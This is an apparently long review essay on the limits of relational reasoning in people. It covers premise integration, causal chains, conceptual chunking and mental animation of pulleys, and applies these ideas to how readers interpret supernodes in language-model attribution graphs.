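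| Children's heights, two ages | 4 | 0% | 44% |

The last row comes from an exploratory experiment with 40 people, and the other three come from preregistered experiments, for which Boger and Franconeri recruited 180 people. In each preregistered experiment, the share of people who found the relation rose by a factor of about 1.6 when the layout highlighted it (for the phones, from 42 to 68 per cent), a large effect for a change that only moved bars. Boger and Franconeri write that people were 1.8 to 3.4 times more likely to find the relation in that layout but, going by their percentages, that range is how many times more often people missed it in the other layout.

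Four bars fit within the usual estimates of how many objects people can hold in mind. But they form six pairs, and there are also overall differences and interactions to notice. Boger and Franconeri argue that people extract these relations slowly, perhaps one at a time, much as they read the sentences of a paragraph. They cite an earlier model by Franconeri and others in which a viewer can judge only one relation at a time, either between two objects or between two groups.

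Their own experiment is only indirect evidence for a limit of one. Someone who set out to check six pairs one after another should be able to do so in fifteen seconds, and the instructions asked for only two comparisons. A viewer who could take in two relations at once might also have stopped before reaching the odd one. The experiment does show that people don't automatically see every relation in a display, even when all its objects are within their capacity.

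Fencl and Matthews (2025), in *2x2 Bar Graph Reading Accuracy Robust to Low-Pass Spatial Frequency Filtering*, studied graphs with two factors at two levels each and found that accuracy held up when they filtered out fine visual detail. Poor eyesight or blurred bars are therefore unlikely to be the main difficulty. Picking out the right comparison seems to demand more than seeing the bars clearly.

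None of this contradicts Halford's result. Someone may be able to relate four variables once they know which ones matter and still fail to notice that River has shrunk. So a reader of a causal diagram may overlook a relation well within their capacity, such as the line from S that ends on the arrow between Q and R, especially if that line is far from the rest of the chain.

### What the limit is a limit on

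Halford, Cowan and Glenda Andrews proposed in 2007 that memory and reasoning have related limits. Cowan's count of items and Halford's count of interrelated elements were both near four. The three suggested that both limits might come from a limited ability to form and preserve bindings, like the one between John and his role in "John loves Mary". Remembering a list of words in order also requires a binding between each word and its position.

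A later memory experiment gives this idea some support. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had people remember lists of words and then tested them on one word chosen at random. They made more errors on longer lists, mostly by answering with another word from the same list and rarely with a word that hadn't been on it. Oberauer fitted two mathematical models to the answers, and in both, longer lists impaired memory for bindings but not for the words.

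A reader of the pond diagram might similarly remember that algae, oxygen and fish were involved, and that some increased and others decreased, but lose track of which did which. This is only a plausible extension, because Oberauer tested word lists, not causal reasoning.

If one resource limits both memory and reasoning, people who are good at one should tend to be good at the other. They do, but researchers disagree about how strong the link is. *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?* reports four studies, each with 412 to 723 participants, that found correlations between .80 and .90. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here is 64 to 81 per cent. *The Impact of Symmetry* cites a meta-analysis with an average correlation of .47, which means about 22 per cent of the variation is shared. It also states that even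 in the strongest results the two measures share no more than half their variation, which is hard to reconcile with correlations of .80 or above.

Even a high correlation wouldn't prove that memory capacity limits reasoning, because both could depend on something else, such as control of attention. Training offers a more direct test of cause. In *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?*, practice improved people's performance on working-memory tasks but not on analogies, which depend heavily on matching relations. This counts against the simplest version of a shared limit, but it isn't decisive, because the practice may have taught people tricks for the memory tasks without increasing their capacity.

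In *An fMRI study of relational complexity effects*, Phillips, Niki and Luo tried to separate the number of items from the complexity of the relations between them. They showed six Japanese university students three pairs of kanji (characters used in Japanese writing), then asked whether a test pair had been among them. In one condition, all six characters were different, as in AB, CD and EF, so either character was enough to identify its pair. The other condition used only four different characters, as in AB, CB and AD, so identifying a pair could require both of its characters.

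The students' brains were more active with four characters than with six, in regions that the researchers associate with executive control and holding visual information. If load depended only on the number of different items, six should have been harder. But the study was very small, and the error counts don't support the scan results. The students averaged 6.2 errors with six characters and 2.8 with four, although this difference wasn't statistically significant.

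John Hummel and Keith Holyoak proposed a different unit, the role binding, in their model of analogy, which is one of the models that bind things to roles by timing. Their model can keep about four to six role bindings separate at once, or roughly two or three propositions (statements that can be true or false). "Fertiliser increases algae" and "algae reduce oxygen" are two propositions with four role bindings in total, since algae fill a role in each. Combining them is within both Halford's limit and Hummel and Holyoak's.

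The two accounts differ more when the same number of roles is arranged in different ways. Two separate two-role relations require four role bindings, as does one four-role relation. If the limit depends only on the number of bindings, the two cases should be equally demanding, but by Halford's measure the single relation is much harder. In the 2005 experiment, a four-way interaction was harder than two separate three-way interactions with the same number of bars, which supports counting the variables that interact. However, participants could finish one three-way interaction before starting the other, so they may never have needed to keep both in mind.

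The doctoral thesis *Analogical reasoning and working memory* reports a series of experiments on analogies in which working memory mattered, but relational complexity affected difficulty less than Halford's work had implied. Differences in how efficiently people process information seemed to explain part of the results.

Sweller's measure, element interactivity, is the closest to Halford's. It counts the elements that a learner has to consider together, and Sweller agreed in his commentary on the 1998 article that the number of interacting variables is a good measure of a task's demands. He emphasises what the learner already knows, because that determines what counts as one element. The same pond diagram can therefore have lower element interactivity for an ecologist than for a newcomer. The ecologist may have learned the link from fertiliser to low oxygen as a single process, while the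 newcomer has to work out how the fertiliser, the algae and the oxygen are related.

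## Joining links into a chain: why four variables does not mean four hops

To study how people join links like those in the pond diagram, psychologists have mostly used simpler material that involves no causes. For example, someone who learns that block A is above block B, and that B is above C, can conclude that A is above C. This is a transitive inference, and the two starting statements are its premises. With two links, it is the shortest possible chain.

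### Two premises, one conclusion

Halford and colleagues count the inference as ternary, even though "above" is a binary relation. *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*, their reply to the commentaries, explains why with the premises "John is smarter than Stan" and "Tom is smarter than John". The first premise means that John comes first or second among the three, and the second means that he comes second or third. Both are needed to place him second, which leaves Tom first and Stan third. Because each premise alone leaves John's place open, a person can't finish with one before considering the other.

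The same inference can be written as an operation on database tables. Suppose a table called Taller has two rows, one for John being taller than Mary and one for Mary being taller than Tom. A join matches rows that share a value, and a second operation keeps only the columns that are needed:

```
Taller:                    (John, Mary), (Mary, Tom)
Join on the shared name:   (John, Mary, Tom)
Keep first and third:      (John, Tom)
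```

The middle row has three people, but the result is an ordinary pair that no longer includes Mary. A reader can join this pair to another one in the same way.

This seems to conflict with the earlier example of who played which game and where. There, three variables formed a chain with the game in the middle, and the relation turned out to be binary. Three people in order of height also form a chain with a shared middle term, and anyone can rebuild the order from its pairs. Halford and colleagues reach a different count because they apply the test for effective complexity to the inference, not to the order. Their three variables are the first premise, the second premise and the conclusion. For four things in the order a, b, c, d, the valid inferences are:

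| First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| a > b | b > c | a > c |
| a > b | b > d | a > d |
| a > c | c > d | a > d |
| b > c | c > d | b > d |

Splitting the table at the second premise separates each first premise from its conclusion. Since c > d appears in two rows, rejoining the halves produces two invalid rows, including "b > c and c > d, therefore a > d". Although a > d is true of this series, it doesn't follow from those premises, because neither mentions a.

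In 1986, Maybery, Bain and Halford tested whether joining premises adds load. As Halford and colleagues describe the experiment, adults read one premise, indicated that they had taken it in, and then saw the second. After indicating that they had combined the two, they saw a test statement and pressed a button to show whether it was consistent with the premises. They also had to say "beep" when they heard a tone during the task. A slower "beep" suggests that the reasoning is taking up more of the person's capacity at that moment.

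The comparison task used premises that don't connect, such as "Tom is smarter than John" and "Peter is smarter than Stan". People responded more slowly to the tone during the second premise when they had to join it to the first, but not in the comparison task. Both tasks required people to remember the first premise while reading the second, so storage alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The number of names is even less likely to explain it, because the unconnected premises mention four people and the connected ones only three.

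Earlier theories predicted that negative wording, as in "John is not as tall as Tom", would be the demanding part of the task, but it imposed less load than joining the premises. Those theories did not account for the load of joining because they were designed to explain differences between versions of the task, and every version requires joining.

The difficulty of joining links may also affect how much people rely on what they already believe. Andrews (2010), in *Belief-based and analytic processing in transitive inference depends on premise integration difficulty*, varied the time available, the order and wording of the premises, and whether the conclusions were valid and believable. As the title indicates, people's use of logic or belief depended on how hard the premises were to join. A correct answer about a familiar subject such as the pond is therefore weak evidence that the reader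 joined the links.

### An eight-item series

If joining two premises takes a three-place relation, a longer series might seem to need a larger one. The psychologists Chalmers and McGonigle suggested in their commentary that, on this theory, ordering eight items would require an eight-place relation, twice the supposed adult limit.

The reply is that a person can build the series one decision at a time. Halford and colleagues illustrate this with five items and premises that arrive in random order. Suppose the first premise is A > C, which gives the string AC. The next is A > B. Now B belongs somewhere after A, but the order could be ABC or ACB. A third premise, B > C, settles it as ABC. Later items go in by the same kind of decision, and none of these decisions requires more than a ternary relation. (Their printed list of premises leaves out C > D, so a solver who had only that list could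 not finish the order, but the method is sound.)

The steps are easier still when children receive the premises one at a time and arrange real blocks as they go. They put a above b and then add c below b, so they never have to consider more than one relation in a single decision. They do much better this way than when they have to join the premises mentally.

Chalmers and McGonigle raised a more basic objection, that people don't need to join premises at all. They relied on experiments in which animals or children learn by repeated trials to choose A over B, B over C, and so on along a series. When offered B and D, which they have never seen together, they tend to choose B. Even pigeons do this. Halford and colleagues answered that learned preferences for particular items are enough to explain the pigeons' choices, without any representation of the series.

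A different task gives better evidence that people form an ordered series. Andrews and Halford showed young children pairs of coloured blocks from a stack of five, then asked them to work out the positions of B and D and to place C. A preference for B over D would not be enough for a child to know that C goes between them. Among children who placed B and D correctly, the share who also placed C correctly rose from 42 per cent at age four to 95 per cent at age six.

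A simple chain with n links takes n − 1 joins, so four links take three joins and twenty links take nineteen. The most complex step is ternary in both cases, so the theory sets no maximum number of hops for a simple chain.

### Why long chains are still hard

People do get lost in long chains, and relational complexity isn't meant to explain every reason for it. One reason is how much they have to remember. A reader who only wants the net effect of the first node on the last can keep one running result and update it at each link, but explaining that effect also requires remembering the nodes in between.

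How much a reader has to remember also depends on the order in which the links arrive. If a reader meets the links of an eight-link chain in sequence, they can join each new link to the result so far. But if they first meet the first, third, fifth and seventh links, no two of which share a node, they have to remember four separate fragments before they can start joining them. A clearly drawn chain avoids this problem because the arrows show which link comes next, but a written description of the same mechanism may present the links out of order.

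The other difficulty is planning the steps, which can be harder than carrying out any of them. Halford and colleagues note that people generally have to be taught how to add large numbers, while they partly develop their own methods for counting and ordering. If a task's structure is too complex for a person to represent, someone else has to supply the method, even if each step is easy.

In the earlier puzzle, five days after the day before yesterday is Friday. Counting back five days from Friday gives Sunday as the day before yesterday, and counting forward three days from Sunday gives Wednesday as tomorrow. Both steps are ternary, since each relates a starting day, a number of days and a resulting day. The hard part comes before the counting, when the solver has to see that Friday is the starting point and that "five days after" means counting backwards.

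A simple chain needs almost no planning, since a reader can start at one end and follow the arrows. In a larger diagram, the reader first has to decide which arrows matter. Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, gave people causal diagrams about everyday subjects such as body weight and asked them to choose what someone should do. People chose better with small diagrams that contained only the relevant causes than with a complex one, and adding even a little other information to a small diagram made their choices worse. Highlighting the relevant path in a complex diagram also helped, even though nothing was removed. This fits the idea that choosing the steps is a large part of the work, but the experiments measured people's decisions, not how demanding the planning was.

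### Counting the load in the invented diagram

In the invented diagram, a word leads through P, Q and R to an output, and S can block Q's effect on R. The counts that follow come from applying the theory to this diagram and are not findings about readers.

The link from P to Q is binary, because whether Q is active depends only on P. The links from the word to P and from R to the output are binary too. As long as S is inactive, joining two links, as in "P activates Q and Q activates R, so P activates R", is ternary by the same reasoning as for the blocks.

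R is active if and only if Q is active and S is not. This relation among Q, S and R is ternary and can't be reduced to pairs. Separate lists of which states occur together for Q and S, Q and R, and S and R would allow Q to be active while S and R are both inactive, which never happens in this diagram.

Now suppose that another feature, T, can stop S from blocking:

```
word ---> P ---> Q ----+----> R ---> output
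                       |
                       +---- T  (stops S from blocking)
                       |
                       S  (blocks Q's effect on R)
```

When Q is active, R is inactive only if S is active and T is not. T matters only when Q and S are both active. Considering all of this together means relating four variables at once. Adding a feature, U, that can stop T from acting on S would make it five.

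| What the reader considers in one step | Variables | Count |
|---|---|---|
| P activates Q | P, Q | 2 |
| Q activates R unless S blocks it | Q, S, R | 3 |
| The same, but T can stop S from blocking | Q, S, T, R | 4 |
| The same, but U can stop T | Q, S, T, U, R | 5 |

The last two rows give the load for a reader who considers all the variables at once, but a clever reader may be able to work in steps. The reader could first use S and T to decide whether the block is in force, then use that answer and Q to work out whether R is active. Both steps are ternary. With U added, the reader can start from U and work inwards in the same way. But first the reader has to see that T acts on S's line and not directly on R, and planning the steps may itself involve all the variables. A question such as "When does T matter?" would also be hard to answer without considering Q and S.

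The load also depends on what the reader already knows. If S is inactive on the prompt, R is active whenever Q is, and T is irrelevant, so the step from Q to R is binary again. The reader needs to consider all the variables only to understand how the mechanism would behave in other cases.

Adding T and U does not lengthen the path from the word to the output, but it could take a reader past the limit, so hop count is a poor guide to relational complexity.

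### Do causal links combine like positions in a stack?

If A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C, however many blocks lie between them. So far we have treated "activates" and "causes" as if they worked the same way, but this inference is less reliable for causal links.

Links can be of different kinds, which complicates joining them. *Causal reasoning with forces* gives the example that sanding causes dust and dust prevents adhesion, so people can infer that sanding prevents adhesion. The first link is "causes" but the whole chain is "prevents", so the reader has to work out what kind of effect the chain has as well as which things it connects. This is called relation composition, and readers also do it with the plus and minus signs in the pond diagram.

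Causal links can also be weak. Let the strength of a link be the amount by which the cause raises the probability of its effect. For a chain in which each event either happens or doesn't, and A affects C only through B,

strength(A→C) = strength(A→B) × strength(B→C).

If every link has a strength of 0.8, a two-link chain has a strength of 0.64. With four links the strength is about 0.41, and with eight it is about 0.17. A reader who has joined all the links correctly should still expect the first event to have only a slight effect on the last.

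The formula depends on the Markov condition, which for this chain means that once B is known, A gives no further information about C. Without it, two real links may combine to give no overall effect. Suppose that four of eight ponds receive fertiliser. Algae bloom in three of those four and in one of the others. Fish die in three of the four ponds with blooms and in one of the four without. Fish could still die in exactly two fertilised ponds and two unfertilised ones, for instance if fertiliser also protected the fish in some way the diagram leaves out. The arrows from fertiliser to algae and from algae to dead fish would both be right, but the conclusion that fertiliser kills fish would be wrong for these ponds.

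People often join causal links without checking whether the first variable affects the last. In *Induction of causal chains*, Ahn and Dennis (2000) showed participants how often X occurred with Y and how often Y occurred with Z, but nothing about X and Z together. Participants were willing to infer that X caused Z, which the evidence didn't justify. *Transitive reasoning distorts induction in causal chains* reports two experiments in which the data contradicted the overall link. The researchers expected people to infer that link anyway, and the title states their conclusion.

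People can also mistake a chain for a direct connection. In *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems*, participants tried to work out which variables affected which. When X affected Z only through Y, they tended to add a direct link from X to Z. They judged whether that link existed correctly only 16 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing.

With familiar events, however, people sometimes accept every link and reject the chain. Johnson and Ahn (2015), in *Causal networks or causal islands*, gave people short sequences of everyday events and asked how much each event caused the next and how much the first caused the third. When Carl studied, learned the material and got a perfect score, participants agreed that studying had caused the score. When Brad drank a glass of wine, fell asleep and had a dream, they agreed that the wine had made him sleep and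 that sleeping had led to the dream, but denied that the wine had caused the dream.

Johnson and Ahn argue that people store causal knowledge as separate "islands". Studying, learning and doing well belong to one familiar story, while drinking and dreaming belong to two stories that both happen to include falling asleep. The links were equally strong in the accepted and rejected chains, so weak links don't explain the difference. The Markov condition also held for the rejected chains.

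The same pattern can appear with physical systems. *Causal Mechanisms* (Johnson and Ahn, 2017) describes an experiment by Rips and Gentner about a closed room containing a pan of water. Participants answered questions about how air temperature, evaporation and air pressure affected one another. They very often said that one variable changed a second and the second changed a third, but that the first did not change the third.

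These results seem to contradict the experiments in which people were too ready to join links. Johnson and Ahn suggest that familiarity explains the difference. With everyday events, people look for a story that leads from the first event to the last, and reject the connection if they can't find one. They have no such story to look for when the material is unfamiliar, so they follow a rule or rely on the statistics. If this is right, a reader might readily join P, Q and R but resist an equally good chain with familiar labels. The explanation is reasonable, but the pan of water fits it less well, because few people have a ready-made story about air pressure in a closed room.

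It is also unclear what people are denying when they reject a whole chain. Nagel and Stephan (2015), in *Mediators or Alternative Explanations*, argue that people may know that A led indirectly to C but still think it wrong to name A as the cause. In their first experiment, 139 participants saw data in which a pupil's sex predicted grades in a sports class. Some then learned that one sex had developed more muscle or agility, while others learned that the teacher liked one sex better. Participants who heard about the biased teacher became less willing to call the pupil's sex "crucial" for the grade, although the numbers were the same and participants remembered them about equally well.

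A second experiment, with 201 participants, used a fairground ride on which a red light signalled that heavy passengers had to leave. People's ratings did not detectably differ between a scale and an honest operator judging the weight, but they did change when the operator enjoyed embarrassing heavy people. The effects in both experiments were fairly small, but they suggest that asking "Did A cause C?" is a poor way to find out whether someone can follow a chain. Asking what would happen to C if A changed would be better, because the reader doesn't have to decide which event to call the cause.

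The research on chain length has a similar problem because it concerns blame, and a person can follow every link correctly and still blame a distant cause less. *A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment* reports three experiments with 1,302 participants, who judged an action more leniently when a longer chain or weaker links separated it from its outcome. They did so mainly because the outcome seemed harder to foresee, and the effect was small when the researchers controlled for other factors. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* discusses why people tend to judge the nearer of two causes more harshly. The nearer cause may seem more physically connected to the outcome, or people may find it easier to imagine how changing it would have changed what happened.

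## Treating several steps as one unit, and what that hides

Segmentation spreads the variables of a task over several steps. Conceptual chunking combines several variables into fewer, usually one. Some of the original variables then can't be accessed, so certain questions can't be answered.

### From velocity to force

Halford and colleagues illustrate chunking with velocity. Velocity is distance divided by time (V = s/t), so the relation has three variables. Someone who understands it knows that covering the same distance in half the time doubles the velocity, whatever the figures are. But a driver can read velocity off a dial as one number, such as 60 km/h. The dial would show the same number whether the car went 60 km in an hour or 30 km in half an hour.

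That single number can then enter a new relation. Acceleration is the change in velocity divided by the time the change took:

A = (V₂ − V₁)/t

This relates four variables. Once acceleration has also become one number, force is mass times acceleration, F = MA, which relates three. Without any chunking, the formula for force would be

F = M(s₂/t₂ − s₁/t₁)/t

and a person would have to relate seven variables at once. By chunking at each stage, they never have to relate more than four.

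Suppose a 1,000 kg car covers 60 metres in 4 seconds, and five seconds later it is covering 60 metres in 3 seconds. Its velocity has gone from 15 to 20 metres per second, so its acceleration is 1 metre per second squared and the force is 1,000 newtons. Someone who remembers only the acceleration can't work out what the force would have been if the second 60 metres had taken 2 seconds. They have to go back to distance and time, which give a second velocity of 30, an acceleration of 3 and a force of 3,000 newtons.

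Halford and colleagues give three rules for chunks:

1. A chunk acts as one element in a relation.
2. While it does, the person can't represent relations between the things inside it.
3. The person can still represent relations between the chunk and other elements, including other chunks.

The loss described by the second rule is temporary for anyone who knows how to calculate velocity, because they can go back to the three variables when they need them. Someone who has only ever seen the dial cannot recover the variables this way.

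Chunking loses no information when a variable has only one possible value. If Jenny is the mother of Tom, Mary and Jill, and no other mothers are involved, "mother of" can be treated as a property of each child, having Jenny as a mother, instead of a relation between two people. Likewise, S can block Q's effect on R in the invented diagram, but a reader who cares only about prompts on which S is inactive can leave S out without losing anything.

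### Why chunks have to be learned

People form chunks when they repeatedly encounter the same elements together. Researchers measuring capacity therefore use material that participants have had no chance to chunk. For example, participants already understand "taller than", but they have not learned the order of John, Tom and Peter as a unit. The invented diagram uses letters for the same reason.

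Halford and colleagues think a major function of expertise is to supply good chunks. An expert's chunks keep the important features of a problem without imposing too much load. A diagram that its designer finds easy may therefore be hard for a newcomer, because the designer has already learned its parts.

A newcomer who is told that fertiliser lowers oxygen in a pond can use that chunk without knowing the steps it contains. The newcomer will give the same answers as an ecologist until someone asks what happens if the pond's owner kills the algae first. Only the ecologist can work through the separate steps to answer. It is therefore hard to judge expertise from a correct summary of a diagram.

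### Shortening a chain

A reader who joins two links of the pond diagram and drops the node between them shortens the chain by one link. The table shows what the reader can still work out at each length from only the remaining nodes and arrows.

| Chain the reader keeps | Links | What if something kills the algae? | What if a pump keeps the oxygen steady? | What if someone removes the fish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
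| Fertiliser → algae → oxygen → fish → larvae | 4 | Can answer | Can answer | Can answer |
| Fertiliser → oxygen → fish → larvae | 3 | Can't answer | Can answer | Can answer |
| Fertiliser → fish → larvae | 2 | Can't answer | Can't answer | Can answer |
| Fertiliser → larvae | 1 | Can't answer | Can't answer | Can't answer |

All four versions lead to the same answer about whether more fertiliser means more larvae. The shorter ones are easier to remember and need fewer joins, although each join is ternary in every version. Which node to drop depends on what the reader will have to explain later. For example, oxygen should stay in the diagram if the pond's owner is thinking of buying a pump.

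Shortening the chain in the invented diagram also hides which step S blocks. If a reader replaces "P to Q to R" with "P to R", they remove the arrow from Q to R, where the line from S ended. They could move that line to the new arrow and still predict R correctly, but the new arrow would not show whether S stops P from activating Q or stops Q from activating R. A researcher using the shortened diagram would therefore not know what to expect when measuring Q while S was active.

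Chunking can also reduce the complexity of a single step. When another feature, T, can stop S from blocking, the reader has to relate Q, S, T and R. Treating S and T as one variable, "the block", which is either on or off, leaves three variables. But the reader then has to separate S and T again to say when T matters.

### Supernodes as ready-made chunks

A supernode in an attribution graph follows the same three rules. It stands for a group of features but acts as one node. The drawing omits links between its members and keeps links between the group and other nodes. But someone else has done the chunking, so the reader gets a label such as "Texas" instead of the experience that normally produces a chunk, and has to trust that the label fits.

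The researchers who developed attribution graphs grouped features by hand, according to what each feature did on a given prompt. One prompt had the model complete the acronym for an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. The researchers merged three features that responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, because only the initial D mattered for the acronym. On a prompt about spelling or capital letters, the same three features might have had to stay separate.

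This flexibility suits the analysis, but it may make the chunks harder to learn. If a feature belongs to different groups on different prompts, readers don't get the consistent experience that chunking requires.

Grouping by hand is also slow. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. They and another team have tried to automate the work. Both teams used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and relied heavily on prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model can complete this with "Austin" by going from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, so Texas is an intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

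### Grouping features by how they respond

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by testing each one on a few extra sentences. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five short "probe" sentences about them, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". The program records which words each feature responds to most strongly in each sentence. Fixed rules then give the feature one of four roles:

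- It responds to the same content word every time, such as "Texas".
- It responds to several related words, such as a painter's name and the title of one of his paintings.
- It responds to much of the sentence without concentrating on any one word, which Birardi and Paulo take as a sign that it represents a relationship or a context.
- It responds to small words such as "is" or "the" just before a particular content word, which suggests that it helps the model produce that word next.

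Features with the same role and the same name go into one supernode.

The extra probe sentences can correct a misleading first impression. On the Dallas prompt, one feature responded most strongly to "is", so it looked like a detector for that word. In the probe sentences it also responded to "the" and "as", and in each case the next word was "capital". The method therefore labeled it "Say (capital)".

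The graph for the Dallas prompt had 1,182 features, and the method put 458 of them into eight supernodes. A published hand-made grouping of the same graph used 21 features in five supernodes. The automatic groups carried 53 per cent of the influence from the prompt to the answer, compared with 30 per cent for the hand-made ones. Even the larger grouping leaves almost half of that influence outside its labelled supernodes.

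Birardi and Paulo tested whether the labels matched what the features did by trying to swap one answer for another. For example, they took a prompt about a city in Indiana, suppressed the groups labelled with Indiana and its capital, and amplified the matching groups for Minnesota. If the labels were right, the model should have named Minnesota's capital. A swap counted as a success if the first piece of the new answer appeared anywhere in the model's continuation.

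| Subject | Swaps tried | Success with the best settings for each swap | Success with one setting for all swaps | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states and their capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 43.6% | 0.7% |
| Book characters and authors | 90 | 77.8% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| Products and company founders | 132 | 41.7% | 34.1% | 7.6% |
| Paintings and painters | 90 | 18.9% | 6.7% | 1.1% |

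The third column gives the main result, but it allows a different choice of groups and a different strength for each swap. The fourth column uses the single choice of groups that worked best for each subject, at a standard strength, so it is probably the fairer guide to how well a label works without adjustment. The labelled groups still did far better than random features for states, books and products, even though the random features had three tries and an adjusted strength. For paintings, the single setting did no better than picking the most influential features regardless of label, which succeeded 7.1 per cent of the time.

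Birardi and Paulo also compared their automatic groups with the hand-made ones, using Dallas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the starting point. The automatic groups changed the answer to Austin for 40 states and the hand-made groups for 38. The hand-made groups amplified an average of four features at a time, and the automatic ones about 97. A label can therefore pass the test while many of the features under it contribute little.

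Some failures suggest what a mislabelled group of features actually represents. When Birardi and Paulo tried to change a Vermont answer to a Kansas one, the model named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka, the capital. The features labelled "Kansas" seemed to represent Kansas cities. They also amplified the "company" group for Oculus to get the name of its founder, Palmer Luckey. The model produced "Rift", the name of the company's headset, as if the group stood for the product. Birardi and Paulo acknowledge that these explanations came after the fact and rest on single cases. Still, a reader who trusted the "company" label would have misunderstood what the next arrow represented.

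### Grouping features by their descriptions

At a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Patel and colleagues presented a pipeline that uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to group features. The model first describes each feature in a few words, based on five passages that activate it strongly and the words it makes more or less likely. The model then reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes named groups, and assigns the remaining features in batches. A final pass merges groups that mean the same thing and drops irrelevant ones. The pipeline costs about five cents to run on a small graph and 60 cents on one with nearly 600 features.

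Patel and colleagues ran the pipeline on 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about other countries. The result included a supernode for the intermediate hop in 97 cases. Of the other three, two had graphs with suitable features that the pipeline didn't group, and one had no such features in its pruned graph.

A program counted a hop as found if its name matched the text of a supernode's label, and the researchers corrected the mistaken matches by hand. The 97 therefore means that a group with the right name was nearly always present. To check that these groups mattered, Patel and colleagues suppressed them and, separately, doubled them. Suppression made the correct answer less likely, and doubling made it more likely. The increase is the stronger evidence, because Birardi and Paulo found that suppressing random features often weakened the original answer too,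 so a drop alone could be general damage.

The same effects appeared on prompts that the model had initially answered wrongly. On those prompts, a reader could correctly identify the middle state or country in the diagram and still not know why the model gave its answer.

The intermediate hop can also disappear when researchers change the unit of analysis. Patel and colleagues repeated the 100 prompts with individual neurons instead of features, and the pipeline grouped only 22 per cent of the neurons, compared with 60 per cent of the features. For a prompt about Burlington with the answer Montpelier, the feature version had a supernode for Vermont, but the neuron version did not.

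A separate test compared the pipeline's groups, or supernodes, with hand-made ones on 15 published graphs. It gave a language model a description of a group and ten feature descriptions, only one of which belonged to a member of that group. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The model picked the right feature 67 per cent of the time for the hand-made groups. For the pipeline's groups, it was right 81 per cent of the time when the pipeline used only the 50 most influential features, and 93 per cent when it used all of them.

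This comparison probably overstates how well the pipeline groups features, because the pipeline formed its groups from the same kind of description that the judge was matching. A person grouping by hand can also look at a feature's links and its role on the prompt. The three "digital" features belonged together because they began with D, which a general description of each one might not mention. When the judge matched supernodes to passages of text instead, both kinds of group scored around 82 per cent.

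### Labels that fit and explain nothing

Patel and colleagues then tried about 200 addition problems, and the results show that a good score can mean little. Earlier research had found that language models add with two parallel pathways, one that computes the last digit exactly and another that estimates the size of the total. The pipeline's supernodes had names such as "plus sign" and "digit tokens", and a language-model judge classified only 12 of the 1,885 as naming any mechanism of arithmetic. Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the judge picked out the right member 87 per cent of the time.

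Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it is informative. "Digit tokens" may be an accurate label, but the group could include features from both pathways. If it does, the diagram would hide the important part of the mechanism, because by the second rule of chunking a reader can't see relations inside a group.

One likely reason is that the pipeline ignores where each feature sits in the network and how it connects to the others. That matters less for Dallas, because "Texas" is a recognisable topic as well as a step in the reasoning, whereas a step such as "the last digits add up to 15" has no obvious topic. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a system that takes more account of the task. An AI agent first investigates what each component does on a set of task prompts, and a language model then groups the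 components by function.

None of these scores shows that a label is true of every feature in its group. A swap tests the whole group at once, so it can succeed because of a few features even if many others are irrelevant. The matching tests sample features one at a time but average the results, and a judge can pick the right feature from ten because the other nine fit worse. A stricter check would test each feature separately and report the ones whose behaviour contradicts the label.

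The judges in Patel and colleagues' matching tests were also language models, and Birardi and Paulo measured changes in a model's output. Neither experiment measured whether people understand a mechanism better with the grouping. Kleinberg and Marsh's experiments give some reason to expect a benefit, since people made better choices with small causal diagrams than with complex ones. But those small diagrams left out irrelevant causes, whereas a supernode can hide relevant ones.

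Researchers could test this directly by giving some readers the grouped diagram and others the separate features, with the same time to study them. The questions would have to go beyond naming the middle step, which anyone can read off a node labelled "Texas". For example, readers could predict what the model would answer if researchers suppressed all the Texas features, or only half of them. The second prediction is more revealing because it requires some knowledge of what is inside the group. Readers who could open a supernode and inspect its members might do better on it than readers who saw only the label.

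## Working through a causal diagram part by part

Most of the experiments on joining links presented them as sentences or data, but the psychologist Mary Hegarty studied people reading a chain from a drawing. She showed them diagrams of ropes and pulleys and asked how a particular part would move when someone pulled the rope. Hegarty uses the term "mental animation" for inferring how the parts of a machine move from a still picture.

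A pulley diagram has the whole chain on the page, as the pond diagram does, so the reader has no premises to remember. But the drawing doesn't show which way each rope and pulley moves, so the reader has to work out these intermediate results.

### Following the rope

In Hegarty's 1992 task, people saw a diagram of a pulley system with a sentence such as "the middle pulley turns counterclockwise" and decided whether the sentence was true. In *Mental animation in the visuospatial sketchpad*, Sims and Hegarty (1997) describe how someone might work out the motion of a lower pulley. Pulling the free end down moves the rope to the right over the upper pulley, so the upper pulley turns clockwise and the strand on its other side moves up. That strand draws the rope to the right under the lower pulley, so the lower pulley turns counterclockwise.

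The parts of a real pulley system all move at once, but Hegarty concluded in *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation*, a 2004 review, that people picture them moving one after another, starting from the rope that someone pulls. People took longer to answer questions about the middle pulley than the upper one, and longest for the lower one. If they could picture the whole machine running, they would have taken about the same time for each. They also looked at the part in the question and at parts earlier in the chain, but not at later parts.

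Hegarty and Sims (1994), in *Individual differences in mental animation during mechanical reasoning*, repeated the task with 33 students and two systems of three pulleys each. For the first system, correct answers took an average of 7.1 seconds when the sentence was about the beginning of the chain, 8.7 seconds for the middle and 11.1 seconds for the end. The times for the second system were almost the same. To check whether later parts were just harder to find in the drawing, the study also included sentences that were only about connections, such as whether the lower pulley was attached to the weight. Those took between 4.9 and 6.6 seconds, and the times did not rise steadily along the chain.

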